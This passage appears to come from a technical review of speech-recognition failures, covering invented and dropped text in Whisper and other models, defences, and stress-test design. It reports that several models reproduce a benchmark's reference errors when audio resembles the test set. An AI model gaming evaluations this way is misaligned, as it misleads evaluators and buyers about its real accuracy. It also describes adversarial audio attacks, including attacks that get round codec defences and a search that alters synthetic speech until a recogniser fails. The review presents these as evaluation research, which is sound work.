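| None | 38.5 | 10.1 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 16.7 |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5 | 5.7 |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9 | 5.2 |

Without an attack or a codec, the WERs were 5.3% and 3.9%, so Mimi removed most of the damage. The conventional codecs, set to very strong compression, helped Whisper but gave wav2vec 2.0 more errors than the unprocessed attacked audio did. The neural codecs often worked best with a medium number of codebooks, because too few damaged the speech and too many preserved the disturbance.

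The researchers then tested attackers who took the codec into account. Rounding makes this difficult because a tiny change to the sound usually leaves the chosen codebook entry the same, so the attacker can't calculate which change would help. A standard workaround is to do the calculation as if the codec passed the sound through unaltered. This attack made little progress, and the neural codecs again seemed to offer strong protection. WERs on Whisper were about 7% even when the disturbance could be five times as large as in the table.

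A stronger attack replaced the rounding with a gradual transition between codebook entries while it computed the disturbance, but the final test still used the real codec. WER rose substantially, especially at low and medium levels of detail, and the advantage of a medium level largely disappeared. The codecs had looked safe before mainly because the earlier attack could not search through them effectively. Prescott and colleagues don't claim that their stronger attack is the strongest possible, so even its results may overestimate the protection the codecs provide.

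Nearly all of these defence tests use clear, prepared speech. A whisper resembles noise, so a filter or codec that barely affects an audiobook could remove more of a whispered message. None of these studies measured that loss.

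## How to build a stress test that finds missing and invented sentences

Most tests of recognisers and defences use clear, prepared speech, which is easy to score but rarely makes a model drop or invent a sentence. A stress test must include the conditions that cause these failures, and enough clips to catch rare ones.

### Why ordinary test sets look safe

Speech collections usually consist of short clips that start with the first word and stop after the last. The people who prepare them discard the silence, music and noise in between, because audio without words is no use for measuring WER. As a result, the clips can't show whether a recogniser would write a stock phrase over the missing silence, or whether it would skip the sentence after a pause if the clip ends at that pause.

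Zolkepli searched for repetition loops and for words transcribed where the Silero VAD found no speech. The full results give an idea of the effect.

| Collection | Material | Failures per 8,000 clips | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube sound, not cut to fit speech | 4,376 | 54.70 |
| AMI | Meetings, distant microphones | 235 | 2.94 |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to fit speech | 33 | 0.41 |
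| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 31 | 0.39 |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean audio, unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11 |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05 |
| People's Speech, clean part | Read speech | 1 | 0.01 |

AudioSet also has many clips with no speech, so cutting is not the only difference between the two datasets, and 54.70% is not a failure rate for dictation. Still, a tester who wanted 100 failures would need about 183 clips from AudioSet and about 24,000 from GigaSpeech.

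The rule needs no correct transcript, so a company can apply it to its own recordings, and it doesn't flag ordinary misrecognitions. But it misses dropped speech and any invented sentence that coincides with real speech. To find dropped speech, the company could flag every stretch of several seconds where the VAD detects speech but the transcript has no words. Someone would have to listen to the flagged stretches, and the search would miss any whisper that the VAD doesn't detect as speech.

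### When models learn the test

Another weakness of public test sets is that developers can tune models to them. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 11 open models. They work at Hume AI, a voice AI company that publishes its own benchmark.

The main test set was VoxPopuli, whose reference transcripts contain many errors. In one clip, the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference has only "Mr President". Writing all four words therefore counts as two insertions, while the six of 11 models that dropped "Thank you" got a perfect score for the phrase.

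To find such errors in bulk, the team compared the references with the output of four models that are good at matching individual speech sounds. If all four made the same correction, the team treated the reference as wrong. When one of the four was being tested, the team relied on the other three. This procedure flagged 1,113 errors, which affect 40% of the clips and about 3% of the words. Human annotators had already corrected a subset of the references, and they had marked 93% of the errors flagged in that subset.

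The six models with the lowest WER on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of these errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. By a rough calculation, a model that reproduces 30% of the errors instead of 10% improves its WER by about 0.2 × 3, or 0.6 points, which is nearly as much as the 0.7-point gap between the two groups.

The researchers also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models still wrote the exact missing number in 30% to 40% of cases. A reader could guess some of these numbers from the rest of the sentence. But several models did worse on new recordings from the same kinds of source, so they were probably also using the sound of the benchmark as a clue.

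Further experiments support that explanation. When the team added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of VoxPopuli clips, five of the six models largely stopped reproducing the errors. Adding more VoxPopuli audio didn't have this effect. All 11 models wrote "Thank you" when a generic synthetic voice read the sentence. So the models can transcribe the phrase, but they leave it out when the recording sounds like the benchmark.

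It is not known how the models came to do this. Some speakers appear in both the training and test parts of VoxPopuli's public version, but the models reproduced no more errors for those speakers than for others. Hume AI's own benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), found signs of tuning in most of the models it covered, but this is not independent confirmation. When building a test, it is safer to make new recordings and keep them private.

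### Three ways to make speech harder

One way to build a stress test is to alter existing recordings. *Speech Robust Bench* applies 114 kinds of disturbance that imitate noisy surroundings, poor equipment, special effects, computer-generated speech and attacks. This gives testers good control because they already have the correct text and can compare results for the same sentence with and without a disturbance. The main findings are that larger models handle the disturbances better and that accuracy differs markedly between demographic groups.

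Altered recordings can't show how people behave in difficult conditions. A program can add noise to a recorded sentence, but the person reading it aloud didn't hear that noise, so they didn't raise their voice, lose their place or start again because of it. Tests made from public collections also have the same problems as those collections. In the VoxPopuli experiments by Lebryk and colleagues, several models kept reproducing the errors in the reference transcripts after the team added noise or echo.

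**Collecting speech from difficult settings.** *A Unified and Reproducible Experimentation Framework for Speech Understanding* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SURE, a framework that uses open collections of speech recorded in conditions such as switching between languages, regional dialects, meetings and cars, and scores every model with the same program. The table shows some of the results as error rates in per cent, based on words for English, characters for Mandarin, and a mixture of the two for the language-switching set.

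| Model | Mandarin–English switching | Mandarin dialects | English parliament speeches | Mandarin in cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 7.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | 25.5 |
| FireRedLLM-L 7B | 7.4 | 3.8 | 11.9 | 24.7 |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 38.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | 11.9 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 45.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 15.9 | 30.7 | 12.6 | 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.0 | 31.8 | 9.0 | 64.5 |
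| Parakeet (English only) | – | – | 6.7 | – |

A single average would hide that the models rank differently under different conditions. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the third-lowest error rate on the parliamentary speeches and by far the highest in cars.

But Peng and colleagues report only total error rates, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how much speech Gemini left out. Their English noise test uses VoxPopuli, the parliamentary set. Parakeet has the lowest error rate there, and a version of Parakeet is one of the six models that often reproduced VoxPopuli's mistakes. The collections also differ in speakers, microphones and topics, so the results can't isolate the cause of a failure.

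**Generating new speech.** Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, describe GATAS, a program that searches for natural-sounding speech that a recogniser gets wrong. It starts with a sentence and a speech synthesiser, which represents each speech sound as a vector h of 512 numbers. GATAS mixes each vector with a random one, n:

h′ = (1 − κ) × h + κ × n

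Every speech sound has its own κ. At 0 the sound stays as it was, and at 1 the random vector replaces it completely. The program then searches for a good combination:

1. It creates 100 sets of κ values, synthesises the sentence with each, and sends the audio to the recogniser.
2. It scores each version by the share of content words that survive in the transcript and by how closely the audio resembles the original.
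3. It combines and varies the best sets to make the next 100.
4. It stops when at most half of the content words survive and the audio quality is still above a fixed limit, or after 100 rounds.

The search needs only the finished transcript, so it would also work on a closed service. In a test with 100 short sentences, GATAS changed the transcript of 98. Ten listeners rated the clarity of a sample of the altered speech at 4.81 out of 5, compared with 4.92 for the unaltered synthetic voice. Each sentence took an average of about 5,000 requests to the recogniser, which would be expensive on a paid service.

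The 98% figure includes any change to the transcript, however small. For example, "hikes" became "Heiks", and "A pound of sugar" became "A town of Shubber". The transcripts differed by only 4.7% of their characters on average, so very few can have lost the whole sentence. The test also used a single synthetic voice and Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model.

Some of these changes may not have been mistakes. The listeners rated how clear and coherent the speech was but did not transcribe it. If the altered audio really does contain the word "town", the recogniser transcribed it correctly. To find dropped sentences, GATAS would need longer messages, a score based on runs of missing words, and listeners who transcribe what they hear.

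### Rules for counting failures

A test also needs fixed scoring rules, so that two people scoring the same transcripts get the same result. Mansoor and colleagues published their rules for dictation. The last column lists important cases that each rule handles badly.

| Failure | Rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing stretch | At least five words in a row are missing | Does not count short answers or short sentences |
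| Cut-off ending | At least the last three words are missing | Does not count a lost final "not" or "Friday" |
| Lost clip | WER is at least 90% | Also counts text in the wrong script, with no speech missing |
| Invented text | The clip has no speech but the transcript has text, or a short stock phrase replaces all the speech | Does not count an invented sentence beside a correct one |

For missing stretches, they also record whether the gap falls in the first, middle or last third of the message. A cluster in the last third suggests early stopping or a fault in end-of-turn detection. One lost ending can meet two of these rules, so the counts should not be added together.

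The rule for invented text suits dictation, but it would miss most of the inventions in the aphasia study, because they usually came after a correct transcript of what the person had said. A test for interviews or medical notes should also count long runs of extra or wrong words, as the fabrication rate does. Tests of short answers should separately count clips that contain speech but produce no text.

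Any threshold is partly arbitrary. Mansoor and colleagues also count a clip as failed at a WER of 50%, because the user would have to retype half the message. A company that only needs searchable meeting notes could reasonably accept a higher WER. Publishing the transcripts lets others apply their own thresholds.

### What the speaker said or what they meant

Someone has to decide which words should be in a transcript before a program can count the missing ones. Suppose a speaker is given the script "Please do not give him the new tablets before Friday" but says "Please do not, please do not give him the tablets before Friday". A transcript of exactly what the speaker said has three extra words and one missing word when compared with the script, but no errors when compared with the speech.

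Mansoor and colleagues prepared two references for each of their 106 English dictations: the script and a transcript of what the reader actually said. The two differed in 85 of the dictations. Out of 10,776 scripted words, the reader skipped 88 (0.8%) and changed 123, and also added 242 words. Even the best systems missed 1.1% of the scripted words on the quiet dictations, but the reader may account for much of that apparent loss.

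The choice between scoring against the script and scoring against the spoken words can also reverse a ranking. Gemini has a setting that removes repeats and false starts. This setting lowered its WER on quiet dictation from 6.9% to 3.9% when scored against the script. Against the spoken words, the WER was 3.7% without the setting and 4.6% with it, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

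To find dropped and invented speech, a tester should compare the model's output with the words actually spoken. The script is better for judging whether users get the message they wanted. Reporting both comparisons takes little extra work once the script and a transcript of the spoken words exist.

A reference transcript of the words actually spoken can also have gaps. Mansoor and colleagues made theirs with a program that suggested a correction wherever several recognisers agreed that the reader had departed from the script. A listener accepted or rejected each suggestion and fixed other differences by hand. If no recogniser detected a departure, the reference could still contain the scripted wording. The reference transcripts in the German interview study were missing some short answers for a similar reason. For the hardest clips, it is safer to have someone transcribe the audio without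 seeing any recogniser's output.

### A small test, worked through

Suppose a company is choosing a recogniser for interviews, and recruits 100 people to make recordings. Each person records:

- three new messages of 50 words in a normal voice
- the same three messages in a whisper
- three messages of 20 words with a silence halfway through, lasting two, five and ten seconds
- three one-word answers, such as "yes", "no" and "seven"

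The company adds 300 speech-free recordings from the same rooms, 100 each lasting one, ten and thirty seconds, because Whisper's rate of invented text varies greatly with clip length. The complete test has 1,500 clips and about six hours of audio.

If the same people record the same messages in normal and whispered speech, differences in voice or vocabulary can't explain a gap between the two. New messages prevent a model from filling in a well-known text from memory, which was a possible problem with the passage in the EARS recordings. Whispering is also a good way to tell systems apart. In the test by Mansoor and colleagues, every system kept its WER below 30% on 67 of the 73 quiet dictations, but at least one system exceeded 30% on 13 of the 16 whispered ones.

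The speakers should make the pauses themselves, because digital silence inserted by an editor lacks the breathing and background noise of a real pause. For this reason, Zolkepli puts recorded room tone around short phrases and uses digital silence only as a control, since Whisper pads every short input with it anyway. A spoken "thank you" could replace a few of the one-word answers, so that deleting that phrase everywhere doesn't improve a recogniser's score.

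The company should play each recording through the complete app, including any voice activity detection (VAD), and leave a second or two of room sound at both ends of the recording. It should log timeouts separately from empty transcripts.

The table shows how two recognisers might do. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Part | Words spoken | Word errors, A | Word errors, B | What counts as a failure | Failed clips of 300, A | Failed clips of 300, B |
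|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal voice | 15,000 | 450 | 750 | A missing stretch | 0 | 0 |
| Whisper | 15,000 | 900 | 1,050 | A missing stretch | 24 | 3 |
| Long pause | 6,000 | 480 | 420 | No text after the pause | 30 | 0 |
| One-word answer | 300 | 60 | 3 | No text | 60 | 3 |
| No speech | 0 | 360 | 27 | Any words | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 36,300 | 2,250 | 2,250 | | | |

Both recognisers have an overall WER of 2,250 / 36,300, or 6.2%. On speech in a normal voice, A has a WER of 3% and B has 5%, so an ordinary benchmark would favour A. But B is clearly the better choice for interviews, because A loses one answer in five, drops the second half of one paused message in ten, and writes words for 30% of the clips without speech. The 60 lost answers add less than 0.2 percentage points to A's overall WER.

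### How many clips are enough

Rare failures need large tests. If a recogniser fails on a share p of clips, and the clips are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that must be no more than 0.05. With a failure rate of 1%,

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the test needs 299 clips, or about 300.

| True failure rate | Clips needed for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
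|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula shows that a clean result in a small test proves little. In the dictation test, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Whisper wrote nothing for the ten recordings without speech. A system that invents text on 26% of such recordings would still have a 5% chance of that result. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in n clips is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3/n.

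Measuring how often a failure happens is also much harder than seeing it once. One failure in 300 clips gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 1.9% for the failure rate. A tester would need about 2,300 separate clips for each recogniser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

These numbers apply only if the clips are independent, and clips from the same person usually aren't. If a recogniser drops one of someone's whispered messages, it will probably drop others. A standard correction divides the number of clips by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of clips per speaker and r measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the results are for clips from the same speaker. The table shows how many independent clips 300 clips are equivalent to when r is 0.3.

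| Speakers | Clips per speaker | Equivalent independent clips |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 100 | 3 | 188 |
| 10 | 30 | 31 |

With that value of r, the company in the example would need 160 speakers, not 100, to reach the equivalent of 300 independent clips. Mansoor and colleagues accounted for this problem in their EARS results by resampling whole speakers to calculate confidence intervals. Clips can also cluster by recording. A single call can supply a dozen clips, so Zolkepli put all clips from each recording in either the training data or the test data.

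Playing the same clip again shows whether the output is stable, but it does not count as another independent clip. When Mansoor and colleagues repeated some of their tests a week later, the results were nearly identical. In the cassette tests, results for gpt-4o-transcribe varied widely from run to run, so a single pass is not enough for some models.

### What a published error rate tells a buyer

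Developers often advertise a model by its average WER on public benchmarks. NVIDIA's *What is the single most accurate open-source speech recognition model available* (2026) recommends the company's own Canary-Qwen-2.5B for English because it averages 5.63% on Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard. A model could get that score even if it dropped one sentence in every 18.

Canary-Qwen is also one of the six models that often reproduced VoxPopuli's errors, so a half-point lead on that test may not carry over to a buyer's recordings. It may still be a good choice, because Lebryk and colleagues found that such models mostly transcribe faithfully when the audio doesn't resemble the benchmark.

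Scoring methods can also change results. Peng and colleagues rate a model by dividing the lowest error rate in the comparison by the model's own error rate, so the best model gets 1. When they rescored one system on LibriSpeech with their own program, its rating differed by about 0.3 from the one implied by its published error rate. A rating of 0.7 means an error rate about 43% higher than the best model's.

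Large differences on relevant speech are more informative. The gap between 3.8% and 31.8% on Mandarin dialects in the SURE results is far too wide for such details to explain. A buyer whose customers speak those dialects could safely use it to draw up a shortlist.

Hugging Face has taken steps against tuning models to the leaderboard's tests. Appen (2026), a data company, describes supplying the leaderboard with private test recordings that model developers can't obtain. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird), a joint post by Hume AI and Hugging Face, announces a new "Benchmark fitting" tab that shows how often each model reproduces VoxPopuli's errors and whether it switches spelling to suit each test set.

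These additions make the scores harder to inflate, but they don't separate lost speech from other errors. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), the paper that describes the ranking, uses WER to compare transcripts.

In 2024, Universal-1's developers published the number of omissions and fabrications per hour and the share of clips without speech for which the model produced text. A buyer can ask the maker of a 2026 model for the same figures. The buyer should also ask whether the test recordings included long pauses, whether the clips were new to the model, and which voice activity detection (VAD) settings were used. If the maker can provide the raw transcripts and references, the buyer can check them for missing endings and missing short answers without repeating the test.

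## Repairs, and why quieter models lose real speech

Developers can try to remove invented text by cutting silence from the audio before transcription, discarding or editing text afterwards, altering the model's calculations while it runs, or retraining it. All of these methods can make a recogniser write less when nobody is speaking, but many also make it drop real speech. Few studies check for this on anything other than clear audiobook recordings.

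### Removing silence first

Barański and colleagues compared several repairs on short speech clips padded with non-speech sound. As in their other padding tests, they used Whisper large-v3 and could detect invented text only when it looped or matched their list of known inventions. The table gives percentages for files in which the added sound did not overlap the speech.

| Repair | Files with detected inventions | WER |
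|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3 | 104.8 |
| Whisper's option to skip long silences | 14.6 | 39.8 |
| WebRTC VAD | 12.5 | 68.3 |
| Silero VAD | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Deleting loops and listed phrases | 0.0 | 17.1 |
| Silero VAD, then deleting loops and phrases | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The zeros in the last two rows are weak evidence, because the team deleted the same loops and phrases that it counted. WER is the fairer comparison. It was much lower with Silero than with the older WebRTC detector, and cleaning up the text afterwards lowered it slightly more.

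Whisper's silence option helped less here, but it can be enough for some recordings. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025), a test on recordings from a poetry archive, reports that Whisper's newer options stopped it from adding text after the end of the audio.

A VAD works very well when speech is clear. When Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ran large-v3 on three collections of sounds without speech, an average of 47.23% of clips ended up with text. Putting the VAD from WhisperX in front of the model reduced that average to 5.24%. This setup rejected none of the LibriSpeech clips, and WER on the main test set fell from 4.06% to 2.67%.

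Audiobook readers are easy for a VAD to detect, though. In the dictation test by Mansoor and colleagues, Whisper lost 44.6% of the whispered words when Silero discarded audio. A VAD also lets some noise through. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds.

### The no-speech threshold

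Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also varied Whisper's no-speech threshold, above which the program discards the text, while applying no other repair. The table gives the percentage of clips without speech that still had text, averaged over their three collections.

| Threshold | Whisper medium | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.08 | not reported |
| 0.5 | 20.42 | 45.99 |
| 0.6 (default) | 29.49 | 47.23 |
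| 0.7 | 42.75 | 56.22 |
| 0.8 | not reported | 64.13 |
| 0.9 | not reported | 72.36 |

Lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 removes almost a third of Whisper medium's inventions but hardly changes the result for large-v3. For nearly half of the speechless clips, large-v3 gives a no-speech probability of 50% or less, so a threshold of 0.5 or higher misses them. At 0.5, the rule discarded very little clear speech, about two of the 2,620 clips (0.08%) in the main LibriSpeech set.

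For large-v3, the rate on one of the three collections rose from 21.35% to 21.43% when the threshold fell, although a lower threshold can only discard more text. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

### Deleting known false phrases

Whisper often invents the same phrases, so a program can search the finished transcript for them. Barański and colleagues call their list of these phrases the Bag of Hallucinations. It includes only phrases that appeared more than four times in their tests on non-speech audio and are unlikely in ordinary English, meaning that a simple language model gives them a log probability below −10.

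"Thanks for watching", with a score of −13.32, goes on the list of phrases to delete. Whisper invented "Thank you" more often than any other phrase, but that phrase scores −9.22 and stays off the list, since deleting it everywhere would also delete real thanks. A program can also align the phrase with the audio and check whether each speech sound has a plausible length, but this takes more computation.

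A list also works best on audio similar to the audio it was made from. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala made their own list from ESC-50 and included "thank you" and "you". Deleting exact matches reduced large-v3's rate on other ESC-50 clips from 44.25% to 38.75%. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, the rate only fell from 76.08% to 75.41%, probably because Whisper outputs different text on those clips. Wang and colleagues found that it transcribed 55.2% of them as "so", which is not on that list.

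Deleting listed phrases is riskier when the audio contains speech. Zolkepli compared Whisper's output with the much longer phrase list behind the benchmark. Where a VAD had found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. On clips with speech from the same collection, the share was still roughly 18% to 22%. Some of those matches may be inventions too, but deleting every match would probably remove many real short sentences. A narrow list is safer. For example, Barański and colleagues suggest that software for doctors could delete any text beginning "subtitles by".

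### Projection: removing a direction

A deeper repair changes the model's activations while it runs, without retraining it. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. In large-v3, each list has 1,280 numbers, so it defines a point in a space with 1,280 dimensions. If the points for clips that lead to invented text differ from the others in a consistent direction, removing that direction from the activations (a projection) may prevent the invention.

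Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala looked for such directions in 1,200 clips without speech. They paired clips for which Whisper produced text with clips for which it produced none, and subtracted their activations. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the pairs differed most. Since neither group contains speech, these directions should reflect Whisper's tendency to produce text from noise, rather than just the difference between speech and noise.

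To remove one direction, the program calculates

h′ = h − α (h · b) b

Here h is the activation, b is a direction with length 1, and h · b measures how far h extends in that direction. The setting α controls how much of that component to remove, with 1 removing all of it. As a two-dimensional example, if h = (5, 2), b = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1, then h · b is 4.6. The new activation h′ is (5 − 2.76, 2 − 3.68), or (2.24, −1.68), which has nothing left in the direction of b. For large-v3, the researchers remove four directions from layer 28 of the decoder's 32 layers.

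The projection raises the model's no-speech probability on noise, so Whisper's usual rule discards more text. It can also raise that probability on real speech. A gated version therefore transcribes each clip normally first, then transcribes it again with the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%. The table gives percentages for large-v3.

| Measure | No projection | Gated | Always on |
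|---|---|---|---|
| Speechless clips with text, average | 47.23 | 4.09 | 0.85 |
| WER, main LibriSpeech set | 4.06 | 6.17 | 12.95 |
| WER, harder LibriSpeech set | 5.87 | 6.57 | 13.13 |
| Speech clips discarded, main set | 0.04 | 2.86 | 10.50 |
| Speech clips discarded, harder set | 0.00 | 1.40 | 11.47 |

Even the gated version discards about 75 of the 2,620 clips in the main set, compared with one normally, and each clip is a complete recording of someone reading aloud. With Whisper medium, gating discards 4.07% of the main set and 9.97% of the harder one. This suggests that gating may discard more speech when it is less clear, although large-v3 shows the opposite pattern.

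Making the intervention stronger increases both effects. Applying projection to two layers of Whisper medium reduced the share of ESC-50 clips with text from 2.75% to 0.13%, but raised the share of main LibriSpeech clips discarded from 4.07% to 11.07%.

Gated projection leaves slightly less invented text than the WhisperX VAD (4.09% versus 5.24%) and needs no separate detector, but it loses clear speech that the VAD keeps. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging rejected clips to be transcribed again or checked by a person, which would reduce the harm from wrong rejections.

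### Steering: pushing the activations elsewhere

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) apply it to Whisper's encoder, before the decoder writes any text.

The simplest form adds the average difference in activations between clips that lead to invented text and clips that don't. On large-v3, this lowered the rate of invented text only from 86.88% to 82.37%. One difficulty is that a single number in an activation usually helps represent many properties of the sound, so changing it has many effects.

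A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate those properties. It converts the 1,280 numbers into 10,240 features and allows only 50 of them to be active at once. Each feature is then more likely to represent a single property. The autoencoder can also convert the features back into activations. Steering with it works as follows:

1. A simple classifier learns which features predict that Whisper will invent text.
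2. The program selects the ten most informative features.
3. It lowers the features linked to invented text and raises those linked to its absence, by a multiple of each feature's usual size. If a feature is usually 0.2 and the multiple is 3.5, the change is 0.7.
4. The autoencoder converts the features back into activations, and Whisper continues with those.

Doing this in two encoder layers of large-v3 cut the rate from 86.88% to 27.33% across 26,963 test clips. It also raised WER from 2.11% to 3.70% on the main LibriSpeech set and from 4.02% to 7.58% on the harder set.

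The damage to Chinese was much greater. On one test set, the character error rate rose from 9.29% to 59.92%. Passing speech through the autoencoder without steering already increased the errors, so Aparin and colleagues think the cause is that the autoencoder had no Chinese speech in its training. Steering only the last encoder layer reduced invented text almost as much, to 29.03%, and gave a LibriSpeech WER of 2.38%, but the Chinese error rate was still 42.87%.

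These rates count clips whose no-speech probability and average log probability would get past Whisper's own filter, so they measure only indirectly how many clips produced text. Some of the test clips are also labeled as containing speech, music or other human sounds, so text could occasionally be correct.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate and still be useless at recognising speech. Steering the first layer of Whisper small brought its hallucination rate down to 0.89%, but its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose to 124%.

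### Retraining on audio without speech

Every layer of large-v3's decoder has 20 self-attention heads, each of which computes its own weighting of the text so far. Wang and colleagues switched heads off to find which contribute to invented text. With heads 1, 6 and 11 off, the share of UrbanSound8K clips that produced any text fell from 99.97% to 24.10%. They conclude that these three heads account for over 75% of the inventions. But the effects don't simply add up, since switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more text than switching off head 1 alone.

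The team then retrained only these three heads on 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the rate was 15.51%, and WER on the main LibriSpeech set rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Inventions longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91.

After the entire decoder was retrained on the same audio, the model wrote text for only 0.01% of the noise clips, but its WER on LibriSpeech was 100%, the same score as a model that writes nothing.

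Three of the studies tested large-v3 on the same 8,732 UrbanSound8K clips. The table compares their results in per cent, with WER measured on the main LibriSpeech set.

| Repair | Invented text before | Invented text after | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated projection | 76.08 | 2.74 | 4.06 | 6.17 |
| Projection, always on | 76.08 | 0.87 | 4.06 | 12.95 |
| Steering, last layer | 95.98 | 30.68 | 2.11 | 2.38 |
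| Steering, two layers | 95.98 | 19.88 | 2.11 | 3.70 |
| Three heads switched off | 99.97 | 24.10 | 2.12 | 3.57 |
| Three heads retrained | 99.97 | 15.51 | 2.12 | 2.19 |

The studies define invented text differently, so the methods can't be ranked by their final rates. Retraining three heads did the least harm to the transcription of clear speech, but Wang and colleagues chose the heads and the number of passes using the same collections they report results on. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala say the retrained model is not public, so outsiders can't test it on whispers or one-word answers.

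Developers can also include noise when they first train a model. *Less is More* (2024) reports that this cut the first Canary model's invented text from 95.61 to 70.75 characters per minute of non-speech audio. For noisy speech, *Listen Like a Teacher* (2025) trains one copy of Whisper on noisy recordings to match the internal results of another copy that receives the clean versions. It reports that the trained model invents less text without doing worse on clean speech.

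### Do quieter models recover less speech?

Zolkepli measured how five versions of Whisper, three from OpenAI and two retrained for Malay, invent text and drop real speech. The table's first results column combines results for room tone, music and other sounds. The second gives the share of commonly invented phrases that the model transcribed when a synthetic voice actually said them. The last gives the character error rate for a typical language among 58.

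| Model | Words on audio without speech (%) | Spoken phrases recovered (%) | Character error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98 | 63.6 | 9.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 92 | 69.8 | 7.5 |
| Whisper turbo | 86 | 68.0 | 7.8 |
| Malay large-v2 | 73 | 31.3 | 105.1 |
| Malay turbo | 17 | 41.1 | 125.9 |

Among the five models, those that write more over non-speech also tend to recover more spoken phrases (r = +0.63, where 0 means no linear relationship and +1 a perfect one). Zolkepli concludes that quiet models delete real speech and accurate models write over silence. Malay turbo, the quietest model, also wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips in which a voice repeats a word or phrase.

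The correlation is weak evidence. With five points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.97, so it could easily be due to chance. It also depends entirely on the Malay models. Among OpenAI's three models, large-v3 and turbo write less text over noise than large-v2 but recover more phrases.

The Malay models may also recover few phrases because they have lost most of their accuracy in other languages, and 92% of the synthetic phrase collection is not in English. Malay large-v2 recovers the fewest phrases even though it still writes words on 73% of the audio without speech, so training on silence can't be the only reason for its poor result.

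Experiments that start from one model and change only the repair provide better evidence for a trade-off. In these experiments, projection and retraining the whole decoder both reduced invented text but also lost real speech.

### Training on the same phrases, spoken and unspoken

According to Zolkepli, training only on noise with empty transcripts teaches a model to write less in general, not to distinguish noise from speech. The proposed remedy is to add recordings in which somebody actually says the phrases the model invents. The model then has to rely on the sound, because the same words are right for some clips and wrong for others.

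To test this, Zolkepli retrained large-v3 to make 33 pairs of models. Both models in a pair used the same settings and trained on the same 36,183 clips, 77% of which had empty transcripts. One of them also trained on 22,845 synthetic recordings of the phrases, which lowered the share of empty transcripts in its training data to 47%.

Every model retrained without the spoken phrases recovered fewer of them than the original model did. Adding the phrases to the training data raised recovery in 32 of the 33 pairs, by a median of 18.6 percentage points. It also reduced the words models produced on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs, by a median of 11.8 points. The table shows percentages for the pair that includes the model Zolkepli considers best.

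| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on room tone | 61.9 | not reported | 2.4 |
| Words on real recordings without speech | 99.9 | 15.0 | 47.8 |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8 | 51.1 | 82.7 |
| WER, LibriSpeech | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Character error rate, average of 58 languages | 30.5 | 68.0 | 39.8 |

The best model therefore improved on the original in both respects, which shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. But the fall from 61.9% to 2.4% was measured on only 42 clips of room tone, where the original wrote words for 26 clips and the best model for one. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, the best model still wrote words almost half of the time. An otherwise identical model without the spoken phrases wrote words for far fewer of those recordings but also recovered far less speech, so the trade-off persists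 between these two models.

All of the retrained models had a higher average error rate across the 58 languages than the original, which an English test would barely reveal. Training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its training data, was lower for models trained without the spoken phrases, because an empty transcript is easy to predict. A developer who chose by training loss would therefore have picked the models that recovered less speech.

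Another limitation is that the phrases in the training and test sets come from the same collection of synthesised voices. Zolkepli acknowledges that a model may learn features of the synthesisers as well as of the phrases. Higher recovery on these clips doesn't show that the model would keep a whispered "thank you" or a hesitant "no" from a real speaker.

The experiment also does not show whether the phrases themselves matter. Adding them increased the amount of speech in the training data and reduced the share of empty transcripts. A third set of models, trained with the same number of ordinary spoken sentences instead, could separate the effect of the phrases from the effect of those two changes.

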